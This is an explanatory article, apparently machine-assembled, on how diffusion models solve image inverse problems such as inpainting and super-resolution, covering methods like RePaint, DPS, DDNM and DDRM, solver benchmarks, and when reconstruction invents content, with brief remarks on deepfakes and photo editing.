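# Diffusion models as image reconstruction tools and their misuse for deepfakes and photo manipulation

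## What is an inverse problem, and what is a diffusion model?

A diffusion model is an AI system that makes images by removing noise step by step. Many text-to-image generators work this way. Training gives the model detailed statistical knowledge of what photographs look like, which engineers can also use to repair photographs that have lost information. The same ability lets a person replace part of a genuine photograph with something false.

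If a photograph of a dog has a square cut out over the left eye, we can tell from the surrounding pixels where the light comes from, what colour the coat is, and that an eye belongs there, but not what colour that eye is, since some dogs have one brown eye and one blue. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) uses a similar picture and gives eye colour as its example of the information lost in the hole.

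The first paper on diffusion models, *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), included a test of this kind. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues replaced the central 100 × 100 pixels of a photograph of tree bark with random noise and had a model trained on bark images fill the hole. A crack in the bark ran into the hole from the left, and the model continued it. The continuation was a sensible guess, but none of the original pixels inside the hole remained to confirm it.

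### The measurement model

Mathematicians write problems like this in one line:

y = Ax + η

Here x is the unknown true image, written as a long list of pixel values (a million for a one-megapixel grey photograph). The measurements, y, are the data from the camera, scanner or damaged file. A is the forward operator, the known process that turns the true image into the measurements. η (eta) is noise, meaning random error in the measurements plus any mismatch between A and the real process. Recovering x from y is an inverse problem.

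Inpainting means filling a hole in a photograph. In this case, A is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies each surviving pixel by 1 and each missing pixel by 0, so a row of pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40, with a hole in third place, becomes 10, 20, 0, 40. For a blurred photograph, A replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which is called convolution. Super-resolution means enlarging a small picture and supplying the detail it lacks. In that case, A averages each block of pixels in the large picture into a single pixel in the small one.

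The form is very general. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, point out that a fast MRI scan is also an inpainting problem. The scanner skips some measurements to save time, but the gaps are among the frequencies that make up the image, so they don't appear as a hole in it. Some kinds of damage, such as JPEG compression, need an A that is not a simple matrix, but the task is still to recover the original image.

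A usually can't be run backwards because it sends many different images to the same measurements. For example, four pixels with values 80, 90, 110 and 120 average to 100, and so do four pixels that are all 100. Someone who has only the average can't tell which block it came from. The changes to an image that don't affect Ax make up the null space of A. For the dog photograph, the null space consists of every possible change inside the square.

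Blur, by contrast, may leave every image distinguishable in principle while shrinking fine texture to almost nothing. If it cuts a pattern to a thousandth of its strength, undoing the blur means multiplying by a thousand, which amplifies the noise as much as the pattern. How much information each kind of damage destroys varies greatly from problem to problem, but all of these problems require information beyond the measurements.

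### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The help comes from knowledge about images in general, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to bring it in:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

The prior, p(x), is a probability distribution over images before seeing the measurements. A good prior gives a dog's face a far higher value than a screen of static. The likelihood, p(y | x), is the probability of getting these measurements if the true image were x, and it depends only on A and the noise. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and dividing by p(y) gives the posterior, p(x | y), which is the distribution over images given the measurements. p(y) is the same for every image and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

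Two completed photographs might agree everywhere outside the square hole but differ inside it, one with a brown left eye and the other with a blue one. The mask multiplies everything inside the hole by zero, so both photographs predict the same measurements and have the same likelihood. The likelihood therefore cancels when their posterior probabilities are compared. If the prior makes the brown-eyed version nine times as probable as the blue-eyed one, the posterior does too, whatever colour the eye really was. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues set up their bark experiment in this way. The known pixels had to keep their values, and the term representing the measurements was constant over the missing ones.

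A posterior is a distribution over images, but a user normally wants one picture. One option is the average of all plausible images, which minimizes the expected squared error. However, averages of sharp pictures tend to be blurry, and averaging a brown eye with a blue one gives a color that matches neither. Another option is to look for the single most probable image. A third is to draw a sample, which means picking an image at random in proportion to its posterior probability. Samples look realistic, but a second draw may look quite different from the first. Daras and colleagues cite a proof that no method can, in general, have both the smallest error and the most realistic output, so a sharp result is not evidence of an accurate one.

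### Where the prior comes from

For a long time researchers wrote the prior by hand. They searched for the image that minimised a sum of two terms:

½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures data consistency, or how closely the candidate image reproduces the measurements after passing through A. R(x) penalises images that look wrong, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In Bayesian terms, R(x) corresponds to −log p(x), so the penalty acts as a simple prior. A popular choice, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. It also turns gentle gradients into flat steps, a flaw that *Analysis Plug-and-Play Methods for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) calls staircasing. With deep learning, researchers instead collected pairs of damaged and clean images and trained a neural network to map one to the other. This worked very well for the kind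 of damage in the pairs, but a new kind often meant training again. A more recent approach is to learn p(x) itself from clean images alone and use A only when there is a picture to repair, so that a single prior can serve many tasks. In *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) used general diffusion models, without retraining, to fill holes in photographs and to colour grey ones.

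### How a diffusion model works

The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins by ruining pictures. Take a training image x₀ and add a little random noise, then a little more, for 1,000 steps. Nobody has to carry out the steps one by one, because a formula jumps straight to the noisy image at any step t:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

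In this formula, ε is random noise, with one independent value for each pixel, and ᾱₜ is a number that starts near 1 and falls towards 0. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, the multiplier on the original image ends at about 0.006, by which point the picture looks like random noise.

To train a diffusion model, the computer picks an image, a step t and some noise at random, mixes them by the formula, and gives the result and the value of t to a neural network, which predicts the noise. The training procedure adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and the actual noise, then repeats with another image. The images don't need labels. Denoising is the simplest inverse problem, because A leaves the image unchanged and the only damage comes from η. A diffusion model is therefore, in effect, a network trained to solve one inverse problem at a thousand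 noise levels.

Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, with no photograph underneath, and repeats one update from t = 1,000 down to t = 1:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · predicted noise) + σₜz

The number βₜ sets how much noise the forward process adds at step t, and αₜ is 1 − βₜ. Each reverse step predicts the noise, subtracts a small share of it, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z with strength σₜ. The last step adds no fresh noise.

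The network's prediction already implies a guess at the finished picture, but the process moves in small steps because early guesses are poor. Thousands of different photographs could lie under heavy static, and the best single prediction is close to their average, which is a blur. A small step in that direction rules out some of the possibilities, so the next prediction is a bit more definite. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as refining coarse structure into fine detail. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, and in samplers that add no fresh noise along the way, the starting noise accounts for all the variety.

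### The score

Much of the literature describes the same method in terms of the score. If every possible noisy image is a point in a landscape whose height is the image's probability, the score is the direction of steepest climb. It is the small change to all the pixels at once that increases the image's probability fastest. For a noisy image x, the score is written ∇ log pₜ(x), where pₜ is the distribution of training images after t steps of noise.

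Computing a slope like this looks hopeless, since nobody can write down the probability of a photograph. A result known as Tweedie's identity gets round the difficulty. As Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives it, for an image with plain added noise of standard deviation σ,

score = (average clean image given the noisy one − noisy image) / σ²

Suppose a pixel reads 140, the noise has a standard deviation of 20, and the best estimate of the clean value is 100. The score is then (100 − 140)/400, or −0.1, and the minus sign means the pixel should get darker. A network that can remove noise has therefore also learned the score.

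This is convenient for inverse problems because taking logarithms in Bayes' rule turns the product of prior and likelihood into a sum. The slope of the log posterior is then the slope of the log prior plus the slope of the log likelihood, and p(y) drops out because it does not depend on x. The diffusion model provides the first slope, and A and the measurements determine the second. A diffusion solver combines the two as it removes noise.

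### Smaller codes and written requests

Running a large network hundreds of times over every pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reported that training the strongest pixel-based models could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and observed that most of the data in a digital image describes detail nobody can see. Its solution, latent diffusion, first trains an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses images into a small code and a decoder that turns the code back into pixels. At a compression factor of 8, a 512 × 512 picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions. The whole diffusion process takes place on this grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. Because the decoder rebuilds the entire picture, even a region that nobody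 wanted to change comes back as a close copy, unless the software pastes the original pixels over it.

The same paper introduced a general way for the model to take written requests. A separate network turns the text into a list of vectors. Inside the denoising network, a mechanism called cross-attention lets each position in the image give more weight to some of those vectors than to others, so the words affect the noise prediction at every step. The model now represents p(x | text), the distribution of images that fit the description, instead of p(x). Samplers can add guidance, an extra term that steers each step more strongly towards the request. Mathematically, a request plays much the same role as a measurement, since both narrow down the set of images. But a request comes from the person typing, not from the scene. If that person asks for a blue eye in the square, the model will tend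 to supply one, with no new evidence about the dog.

### Deepfakes and altered photographs

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made or altered by AI, that falsely depicts a real person or event. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) explains that the word originally referred to deep neural networks. The European Union's AI Act defines the term more broadly, covering content that resembles existing objects and places as well as people and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" (quoted by the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 8 new rules on deepfakes*).

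Both definitions cover two different things, a wholly generated image and an altered photograph. In its vocabulary for labelling media, IPTC (2024), which sets technical standards for the news industry, labels the first "Created using Generative AI" and the second "Edited with Generative AI", and lists inpainting as an example of editing. IPTC left out the term "deepfake" because its labels describe only how someone made a picture, not their intent. In terms of the measurement model, a wholly generated image has no y. An altered photograph has real measurements over most of its area and invented content in the rest, so a viewer who checks the street, the clothes or the shadows may find that they are all genuine.

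## How does a diffusion model fill in missing parts of an image?

A diffusion model turns noise into a plausible photograph. To fill a hole in an existing photograph, its output must also agree with the surviving pixels. Most diffusion solvers leave the trained network unchanged and add a correction at every denoising step. They differ mainly in how they compute that correction.

### Where the correction comes from

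Ordinary generation follows the score of the noisy images, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ). Sampling from the posterior works the same way, but with the score of the noisy images given the measurements, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ | y). Bayes' rule splits this score into a prior part and a measurement part, just as it does for clean images:

∇ log pₜ(xₜ | y) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The trained network already provides the prior's score, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ). Reconstruction still requires the measurement term, ∇ log p(y | xₜ), which describes how to change the noisy image to make the measurements y more probable.

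This term is easy to compute for a clean image x₀. If the measurements contain Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_y, it equals Aᵀ(y − Ax₀)/σ_y². The difference y − Ax₀ is the misfit, and Aᵀ (the transpose of A) spreads the misfit back over the pixels that contributed to it. With a mask, the term pulls each surviving pixel towards its recorded value and is zero inside the hole.

At intermediate noise levels there is no such formula. The camera recorded a clean scene, and the algorithm added the noise in xₜ afterwards, so the measurements are related to xₜ only through the clean image underneath. Their probability is therefore an average over every clean image that could lie there:

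p(y | xₜ) = ∫ p(y | x₀) p(x₀ | xₜ) dx₀

Nobody can write down a formula for p(x₀ | xₜ), the distribution of possible clean photographs given a noisy one. It can be sampled, but *Constrained Particle Seeking* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation, because each sample may need its own denoising run. With a 1,000-step model, averaging over 100 clean images at every step would take about 50 million network passes to restore one picture.

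An engineer can avoid the integral by training a network that takes the measurements as an extra input and learns the conditional score directly. Daras and colleagues note that this works only for an A chosen before training. Solvers that reuse a general-purpose model have to approximate the measurement term or avoid computing it.

### Replacing the known pixels

The simplest way around it is to paste the known pixels back in at every step. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, built an inpainting method on this idea. The software runs an ordinary denoising step on the whole picture. It also takes the original photograph and adds as much noise as the picture should have at that point. Then it joins the two, with the known region from the noisy original and the hole from the denoised picture:

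xₜ₋₁ = m ⊙ (√ᾱₜ₋₁ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε) + (1 − m) ⊙ xₜ₋₁(denoised)

The mask m is 1 at known pixels and 0 in the hole, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the brackets, x₀ only has to be correct at the known pixels, since the mask discards the rest. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) uses RePaint to fill in dead regions of a particle detector and writes the update in this form. It notes that ᾱ₀ = 1 at the last step, so the known values are recovered exactly.

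According to Daras and colleagues, the replacement step is the same as the one in Song and colleagues' 2020 work. Used alone, it gives disappointing pictures. When Lugmayr and colleagues tried it on a photograph of a dog, the hole filled with fur that matched the dog's coat but made no sense in that place. They blame the way the known pixels are pasted in, with noise added without regard to what the model has generated. Each replacement therefore undoes part of the fit that the last denoising step achieved. Late steps can make only small changes, so they cannot repair a bad match.

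To fix this, RePaint adds noise to the whole picture again after joining the regions, then repeats the denoising. Some of the generated content survives under the new noise, so each repeat can fit the hole more closely to its surroundings. The final version uses 250 noise levels, jumps back ten levels at a time and makes about ten passes over each stretch, which takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single run.

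Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. Lugmayr and colleagues compared repeated passes with a slower, finer schedule that used the same number of network evaluations, on 32 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of objects and animals. They scored the results with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs the reconstruction and the original through an image-recognition network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between the two, so a lower score is better. A single run of 250 steps scored 0.168, a single run of 1,000 steps scored 0.161, and four passes over 250 steps scored 0.134.

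### Following the misfit through the denoiser

Pasting only works when the measurements are pixels. A blurred photograph has no untouched pixels to paste, and with noisy data the method would copy the noise as well. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems*, proposed a more general approach, usually called DPS. It replaces the integral with a single image. The denoiser's estimate, x̂₀, is the average of all the clean images that could lie under xₜ, and DPS treats this average as if it were the only candidate:

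p(y | xₜ) ≈ p(y | x̂₀)

Each step then goes as follows.

1. Run the network on xₜ and compute the clean estimate x̂₀.
2. Take an ordinary reverse step, including its fresh noise.
3. Pass x̂₀ through the forward operator and compute the squared misfit, ‖y − A(x̂₀)‖².
4. Work out how the misfit would change with each pixel of xₜ, and move the result of the ordinary step in the direction that reduces it.

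The last stage uses backpropagation, the same calculation that adjusts a network's weights in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. This roughly doubles or triples the computation per step. It also requires a forward operator A with a usable derivative, though A need not be linear. *Constrained Particle Seeking* presents a method meant to avoid the derivative requirement. Chung and colleagues used backpropagation to recover faces from only the magnitudes of their frequencies, without any phase information, a problem that pasting and matrix methods can't handle.

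Replacing an average of likelihoods with the likelihood of an average can be very inaccurate. Suppose a pixel is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a camera with noise of standard deviation 0.1 records it as 1. Half of the candidates match the measurement exactly, so the correct average likelihood is half the maximum. The average candidate is 0.5, which is five standard deviations from the measurement, so its likelihood is only about four millionths of the maximum. Mathematicians call this difference a Jensen gap. Chung and colleagues derived an upper bound on it that shrinks as the measurement noise grows, which may explain why DPS works well on noisy data.

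### One step with two pixels

A two-pixel example shows how measuring one part of an image affects the estimate of another. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have a Gaussian prior in which each value has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually look alike. A camera records the first pixel as exactly 0.8 and misses the second.

For a Gaussian prior, the best denoiser is a matrix. If C is the covariance matrix of the prior and the added noise has standard deviation 1, the matrix is C(C + I)⁻¹, which gives

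x̂₁ = 0.373 · x₁ + 0.282 · x₂

x̂₂ = 0.282 · x₁ + 0.373 · x₂

Suppose the noisy image is (0, 0). The clean estimate is also (0, 0), so the misfit on the recorded pixel is 0.8. The gradient of the squared misfit is −2 × 0.8 × (0.373, 0.282), or (−0.597, −0.451). If we ignore the ordinary reverse step, a correction with step size 1 moves the noisy image to (0.597, 0.451). The denoiser now estimates the recorded pixel at 0.35 and the missing one at 0.34, so the misfit falls from 0.8 to 0.45.

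The missing pixel moved about three quarters as far as the recorded one, even though it had no measurement of its own. It moved only because of the 0.282 in the denoiser, which comes from the correlation in the prior. In a photograph, the same mechanism extends a skin tone or the line of a cheekbone into the missing area.

How far the missing pixel moves relative to the recorded one depends on the noise level. At a noise level of 10, it moves 90% as far, and at 0.1, less than 5% as far. The measurements therefore shape the contents of a hole mainly at high noise, when the picture is still vague, and after that the prior mostly determines them. But DPS is least accurate at high noise. *Solving General Noisy Inverse Problem via Posterior Sampling* (2024) shows that DPS's guidance becomes accurate only in the later stages. In one of the paper's super-resolution examples, DPS still had a blank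 picture at step 900, near the start of the run, when the paper's own method already had the outline of a chicken.

The size of the correction is another problem. In this example DPS gets the direction exactly right, but its formula divides the misfit by the variance of the measurement noise and leaves out the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean pixel, a variance of 0.373. If the camera noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula would make the correction 38 times too strong. In practice, Chung and colleagues instead set the strength by dividing a constant, tuned for each task, by the size of the current misfit. Other solvers include the denoiser's uncertainty. Daras and colleagues describe ΠGDM, which spreads the candidates around x̂₀ with a width set by hand, and moment matching, which computes the spread from the denoiser's derivative. Moment matching is exact for a Gaussian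 prior but takes more computation.

The exact posterior for the missing pixel has mean 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, a standard deviation of about 0.44. A correct sampler should give a different value each time, with about two thirds between 0.28 and 1.16. A method that looks for the most probable image would return 0.72 every time. *DAPS++* (2025) cites studies in which DPS behaves more like such a method than like a true sampler. If so, someone who runs DPS several times and gets similar pictures may wrongly conclude that the measurements determine the missing pixels.

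For photographs there is no exact answer to check against, so *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) tests DPS and two other solvers on problems where a slower method, Gibbs sampling, can provide reliable reference samples. It runs each solver once with a learned denoiser and once with a near-perfect one, so that researchers can separate the solver's errors from the network's.

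### Fixing the measured part

Projection methods divide the image into the part that the measurement operator A preserves and the part it destroys. They take the preserved part from the measurements and use the diffusion model to generate only the rest.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, gave the simplest version, DDNM. At each step it changes the clean estimate to

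x̂₀(corrected) = A†y + (I − A†A) x̂₀

A† is the pseudo-inverse of A, the closest substitute when A has no inverse. A†y is the part of the image that the measurements determine. Multiplying the model's estimate by I − A†A keeps only its null-space part, which A maps to zero.

In super-resolution, for example, suppose a camera averaged four pixels into a single value of 100, and the model's current estimate of the four is 70, 80, 100 and 130. These average 95, which doesn't match the measurement. A†y is four copies of 100. The null-space part of the estimate is its deviations from its own average, which are −25, −15, 5 and 35. Adding the two gives 75, 85, 105 and 135, which average exactly 100, so DDNM has corrected the brightness and kept the model's texture. For a hole in a photograph, A† is the mask, so the formula keeps the known pixels and fills the hole with the model's estimate. DDNM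 then adds noise for the next step, which lets the model smooth out any mismatch between the two parts.

Any texture would have passed this test, because A(I − A†A) is zero. Wang and colleagues demonstrated DDNM's data consistency at enlargements of up to 256 times in each direction, where each input pixel determines only the average of 65,536 output pixels. They also restored an old photograph by multiplying together separate operators for lost colour, low resolution and scratches, with a mask marking the damaged areas.

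Matching the measurements exactly is a mistake when they are noisy, because the reconstruction then reproduces the noise. Wang and colleagues' improved version, DDNM+, weakens the correction according to the noise level and adds repeated passes similar to RePaint's. Chung and colleagues showed how much exact matching can worsen the result by comparing DPS with MCG, an earlier method that follows the same gradient but then forces the result to match the measurements. In tests on 1,000 face photographs with noise of standard deviation 0.05, MCG had an LPIPS of 0.520 when enlarging the faces fourfold, against 0.214 for DPS (lower is better).

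*Denoising Diffusion Restoration Models* (Kawar, Elad and colleagues, 2022) introduces DDRM, which handles noise in finer detail. It uses the singular value decomposition to break a linear A into patterns that don't interact. Each pattern has a singular value s, the factor by which A multiplies its strength. For a mask, the patterns are single pixels, and s is 1 or 0. For a blur, they are waves, and s falls towards 0 as the waves get finer. Daras and colleagues describe the result as inpainting among the patterns, some of which are present, some missing and some faint.

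To recover a faint pattern, DDRM divides its measured value by s, which amplifies the noise. If a blur cuts a wave to a tenth of its strength and the measurement noise is 0.05, the recovered wave carries noise of 0.5. While the diffusion noise is above 0.5, DDRM can use the measured wave and add just enough noise to match the current level. Once the diffusion noise falls below 0.5, the measured wave is too noisy for the current level, and DDRM relies mostly on the denoiser. For patterns with s = 0, it relies on the denoiser at every step.

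The method is fast because it needs few steps and no backpropagation. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Kawar and colleagues used 20 steps and reported better pixel accuracy than three other methods that took between 500 and 1,500 steps. However, the method requires computing the decomposition. *Improving Diffusion Posterior Samplers with Lagged Temporal Corrections for Image Restoration* (2026) explains that a Fourier transform does this for common blurs, but the computation may be infeasible for a complicated forward operator.

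### Solving an optimisation problem

Plug-and-play methods keep the older sum of a data term and a penalty, but let a denoiser do the work of the hand-written penalty. DiffPIR does so at every diffusion step, where it looks for the image x that minimises

½‖y − Ax‖² + (λₜ/2)‖x − x̂₀‖²

The result combines the measurements with the model's clean estimate. For a recorded pixel, it is the weighted average (y + λₜx̂₀)/(1 + λₜ), where y is the measurement, x̂₀ is the estimate and λₜ is the weight of the estimate relative to the measurement. If the measurement is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.4, the pixel becomes 0.6 when λₜ = 1 and about 0.76 when λₜ = 0.1. According to Daras and colleagues, DiffPIR ties λₜ to the signal-to-noise ratio at each step and calculates the result with a direct formula.

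With a mask, neither this calculation nor the corrections in RePaint and DDNM directly change the missing pixels. Those pixels adjust only when the next denoising step spreads the new information, whereas DPS changes them immediately because its gradient passes through the denoiser.

RED-diff gives up the gradual descent from noise altogether. It belongs to the variational methods, which approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, in this case a Gaussian with mean μ. It starts from a candidate picture μ and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce

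‖y − A(μ)‖² / (2σ_y²) + average of λₜ‖predicted noise − actual noise‖²

To estimate the average, RED-diff adds a random amount of noise to μ and runs the network on the result. If μ looks like a real photograph, the network can usually separate the noise from the picture. If it can't, RED-diff uses the error to adjust μ. This process produces a single image. A narrow Gaussian can't cover both a brown-eyed dog and a blue-eyed one, so the search ends at one of them or at something in between.

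### Samplers that converge to the posterior

Janati, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods*, note that DPS-style guidance is systematically biased because it follows an approximation of the measurement term. More computing time doesn't remove this bias, whereas asymptotically exact samplers are designed to eliminate it as computing time increases.

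Particle methods denoise many candidate images at once. After each step, they weight each candidate by how well it fits the measurements, then copy those with high weights and discard those with low ones. The Twisted Diffusion Sampler uses DPS to propose each move and uses the weights to correct DPS's errors. As the number of candidates grows without limit, the collection approaches the true posterior. For large images, the number needed can be enormous. Janati and colleagues describe how, in high dimensions, almost all the weight collects on a few candidates, so the rest contribute almost nothing.

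Another approach alternates between sampling two images, x and z, that are loosely tied together. The first step samples a z that fits the measurements and lies near x. The second samples an x that is plausible under the prior and lies near z, which is a denoising problem that a diffusion model can handle well. Daras and colleagues show that the distribution of x approaches the posterior as the tie between them tightens.

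Daras and colleagues cite a proof that for some inverse problems every algorithm takes impractically long to sample the posterior, even though generating images from the same prior is fast. Even an exact sampler depends on the prior that the model has learned, so if the training photographs contained hardly any blue-eyed dogs, it would hardly ever produce one.

For linear problems, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM*, introduced Posterior-DDIM, a solver that needs much less computation. It splits the problem into patterns as DDRM does. For each pattern, it uses the measurement if that is clearer than the current noisy image and follows the model otherwise, with a correction term where the singular values differ. They proved that the output converges to the posterior as the steps become finer, provided the model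 has learned the prior perfectly. Real models learn the prior imperfectly and real runs take a finite number of steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular restored photograph is accurate.

### Working on compressed codes

Latent diffusion complicates this because the model works on a compressed code, while the measurements are of pixels. To compare the two, a solver has to run the decoder, so the forward operator becomes A(Dec(z)), where z is the code. The decoder is a neural network, so the problem is non-linear even for a simple mask, and the shortcuts in DDRM and DDNM no longer apply directly. Running the decoder at every step also offsets some of the time saved by compression.

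DPS needs little change to work with latent codes. The solver denoises the code, decodes the estimate, measures the misfit in pixels and adjusts the code using the gradient computed back through both networks. The results are often poor, which Daras and colleagues attribute to the fact that several codes can decode to pictures that fit the measurements. The gradient step may move towards one code while the denoiser moves towards another. A solver called PSLD adds a penalty on the difference between a code and the result of decoding and re-encoding it. ReSample instead searches for a code whose decoded picture fits the measurements, then blends it into the noisy code in proportions suited to the noise level. Many latent models also accept text, so some of these solvers use a written description as further guidance.

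### How accurate are the solvers?

Besides LPIPS, most comparisons report PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and higher is better. A typical error of 0.05 per pixel gives 26 dB, and halving the error adds 6 dB. PSNR favours blurry results, while LPIPS penalises blur more heavily. Both need the true image, so they can be used in tests but not when somebody restores a photograph whose original is lost.

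Jiao and colleagues compared six diffusion solvers on celebrity faces from CelebA and on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The inpainting test removed half the pixels at random. In the super-resolution test, each measurement was the average of a 4 × 4 pixel block. The measurement noise was 0.05 in both tests. Each solver had 100 network evaluations, except DPS, which had 1,000. The table gives PSNR in dB, then LPIPS multiplied by 100, for single reconstructions. The baseline, A†y, leaves holes empty and enlarges pictures by copying pixels.

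| Solver | Faces, half the pixels missing | ImageNet, half the pixels missing | Faces, 4× enlargement | ImageNet, 4× enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.70 / 76.07 | 14.21 / 67.42 | 23.64 / 68.72 | 21.85 / 65.34 |
| DPS | 32.80 / 16.32 | 30.15 / 17.76 | 27.98 / 23.10 | 24.44 / 31.81 |
| DDRM | 32.81 / 16.78 | 29.99 / 17.11 | 29.20 / 21.92 | 25.66 / 34.88 |
| DDNM+ | 32.81 / 16.78 | 30.00 / 17.07 | 29.20 / 21.91 | 25.62 / 34.39 |
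| RED-diff | 7.96 / 78.27 | 9.85 / 83.92 | 24.98 / 50.59 | 22.74 / 53.24 |
| ProjDiff | 33.44 / 15.32 | 31.32 / 13.87 | 29.49 / 20.89 | 25.73 / 33.03 |
| Posterior-DDIM | 33.23 / 15.06 | 31.06 / 14.31 | 29.84 / 22.02 | 25.90 / 32.84 |

All the solvers except RED-diff perform similarly. On faces with half the pixels missing, the other five differ by at most 0.64 dB. The kind of damage matters far more, since each of the five scores 3 to 6 dB lower on fourfold enlargement than on scattered missing pixels. A score of 33 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02, less than half the noise in the known pixels, so these solvers are removing noise from the known pixels as well as filling in the missing ones.

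DPS has the lowest PSNR of the five on enlarged ImageNet pictures but the best LPIPS, which illustrates the trade-off between small errors and realistic detail. Averaging several reconstructions reduces error but makes the results less realistic. When Jiao and colleagues averaged four runs of their solver on the incomplete faces, PSNR rose from 33.23 to 34.24, but FID, which compares the statistics of a set of outputs with those of real photographs, worsened from 25.33 to 27.15.

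Small differences in the table deserve caution because Jiao and colleagues copied the figures for DPS, DDRM and RED-diff from an earlier paper, but explored settings for their own solver on the same tasks and datasets. RED-diff's inpainting scores are worse than those for leaving the holes empty, which suggests a failed configuration rather than a fair measure of the method.

The inpainting test is also an easy one. When half the pixels disappear at random, the chance that a missing pixel has lost all eight of its neighbours is 1 in 256, so nearly every gap has a surviving pixel right next to it. In a much harder test, Lugmayr and colleagues kept only the central 64 × 64 pixels of a 256 × 256 face and had RePaint fill in the other fifteen sixteenths. RePaint's LPIPS was 0.435, clearly worse than the 0.342 of LaMa, a network trained specifically to fill holes. Yet people who compared the two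 results side by side chose RePaint's as more realistic about three quarters of the time. RePaint's faces often differed from the one in the original photograph, and Lugmayr and colleagues concluded that LPIPS is unsuitable for judging holes of this size.

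## When does reconstruction recover what was there, and when does it invent?

Filling in most of a face is much harder than filling scattered gaps, because many more realistic images fit the measurements. Denker and colleagues use this difference to sort inverse problems into three types.

### Three types of inverse problem

In an ill-conditioned problem, no two images produce the same measurements, so the main obstacle is noise. Examples include removing a known blur and reconstructing an image from a low-dose CT scan that covers every angle. The prior only has to suppress the noise, so it matters less as the data get cleaner.

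In an identifiable problem, many images produce the same measurements, but only one of them looks real, apart from tiny variations. Filling in scattered missing pixels is a typical case. Any value in a gap would fit the data, but nearly all would leave speckles that no camera produces. Reconstructing fast MRI scans and mildly enlarging images are usually identifiable problems too.

In a non-identifiable problem, several clearly different images fit the measurements and all of them look real. Examples include filling the square hole over the dog's eye, colouring a black-and-white photograph, enlarging an image by an extreme factor, and working out a three-dimensional shape from a single picture. A more precise camera doesn't help, because the missing information was never in the measurements.

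Denker and colleagues make this precise by taking the set of all plausible images and keeping those that fit the measurements to within a tolerance δ, so that ‖Ax − y‖² ≤ δ. Calling the remaining set S, they measure the largest distance between any two images in it, its diameter:

diam(S) = sup ‖x₁ − x₂‖, for x₁ and x₂ in S

A small diameter means the data and the prior together allow essentially one answer. In a non-identifiable problem, the diameter stays large even as δ falls to zero.

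Nobody can compute this number for real photographs, since nobody can list all the plausible ones. It also gives a very unlikely but plausible alternative the same weight as a likely one. Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of how much a photograph's meaning has changed. Changing a digit on a number plate might alter 200 pixels by 0.5 each, for a squared distance of 50. Brightening every pixel of a one-megapixel photograph by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, gives a larger squared distance, 100.

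The diameter explains why the shape of the missing area matters so much. Denker and colleagues remove 60% of the pixels from the dog photograph at random, and the dog is still easy to recognise. An eye that covers 400 pixels would keep about 160 of them, enough to show its colour. A box can remove far fewer pixels overall and still cover the whole eye. Image editing is non-identifiable for the same reason. The person editing selects a region and discards what the camera recorded there, and many different replacements would fit the surroundings.

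The types have no sharp boundaries between them. Denker and colleagues treat twofold enlargement of a face as identifiable and fourfold enlargement as non-identifiable, although both use the same kind of forward operator.

### Small errors and realistic pictures

Suppose a missing pixel can only be white (+1) or black (−1). Given the rest of the picture, it is white with probability 0.7 and black with probability 0.3. What should an algorithm put there?

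Suppose a pixel has a 70% chance of being white (1) and a 30% chance of being black (−1). Its average value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. Guessing 0.4 gives a squared error of 0.36 if the pixel was white and 1.96 if it was black, so the mean squared error is 0.84, the lowest of any fixed guess. But 0.4 is a shade of grey, and the real pixel was either black or white.

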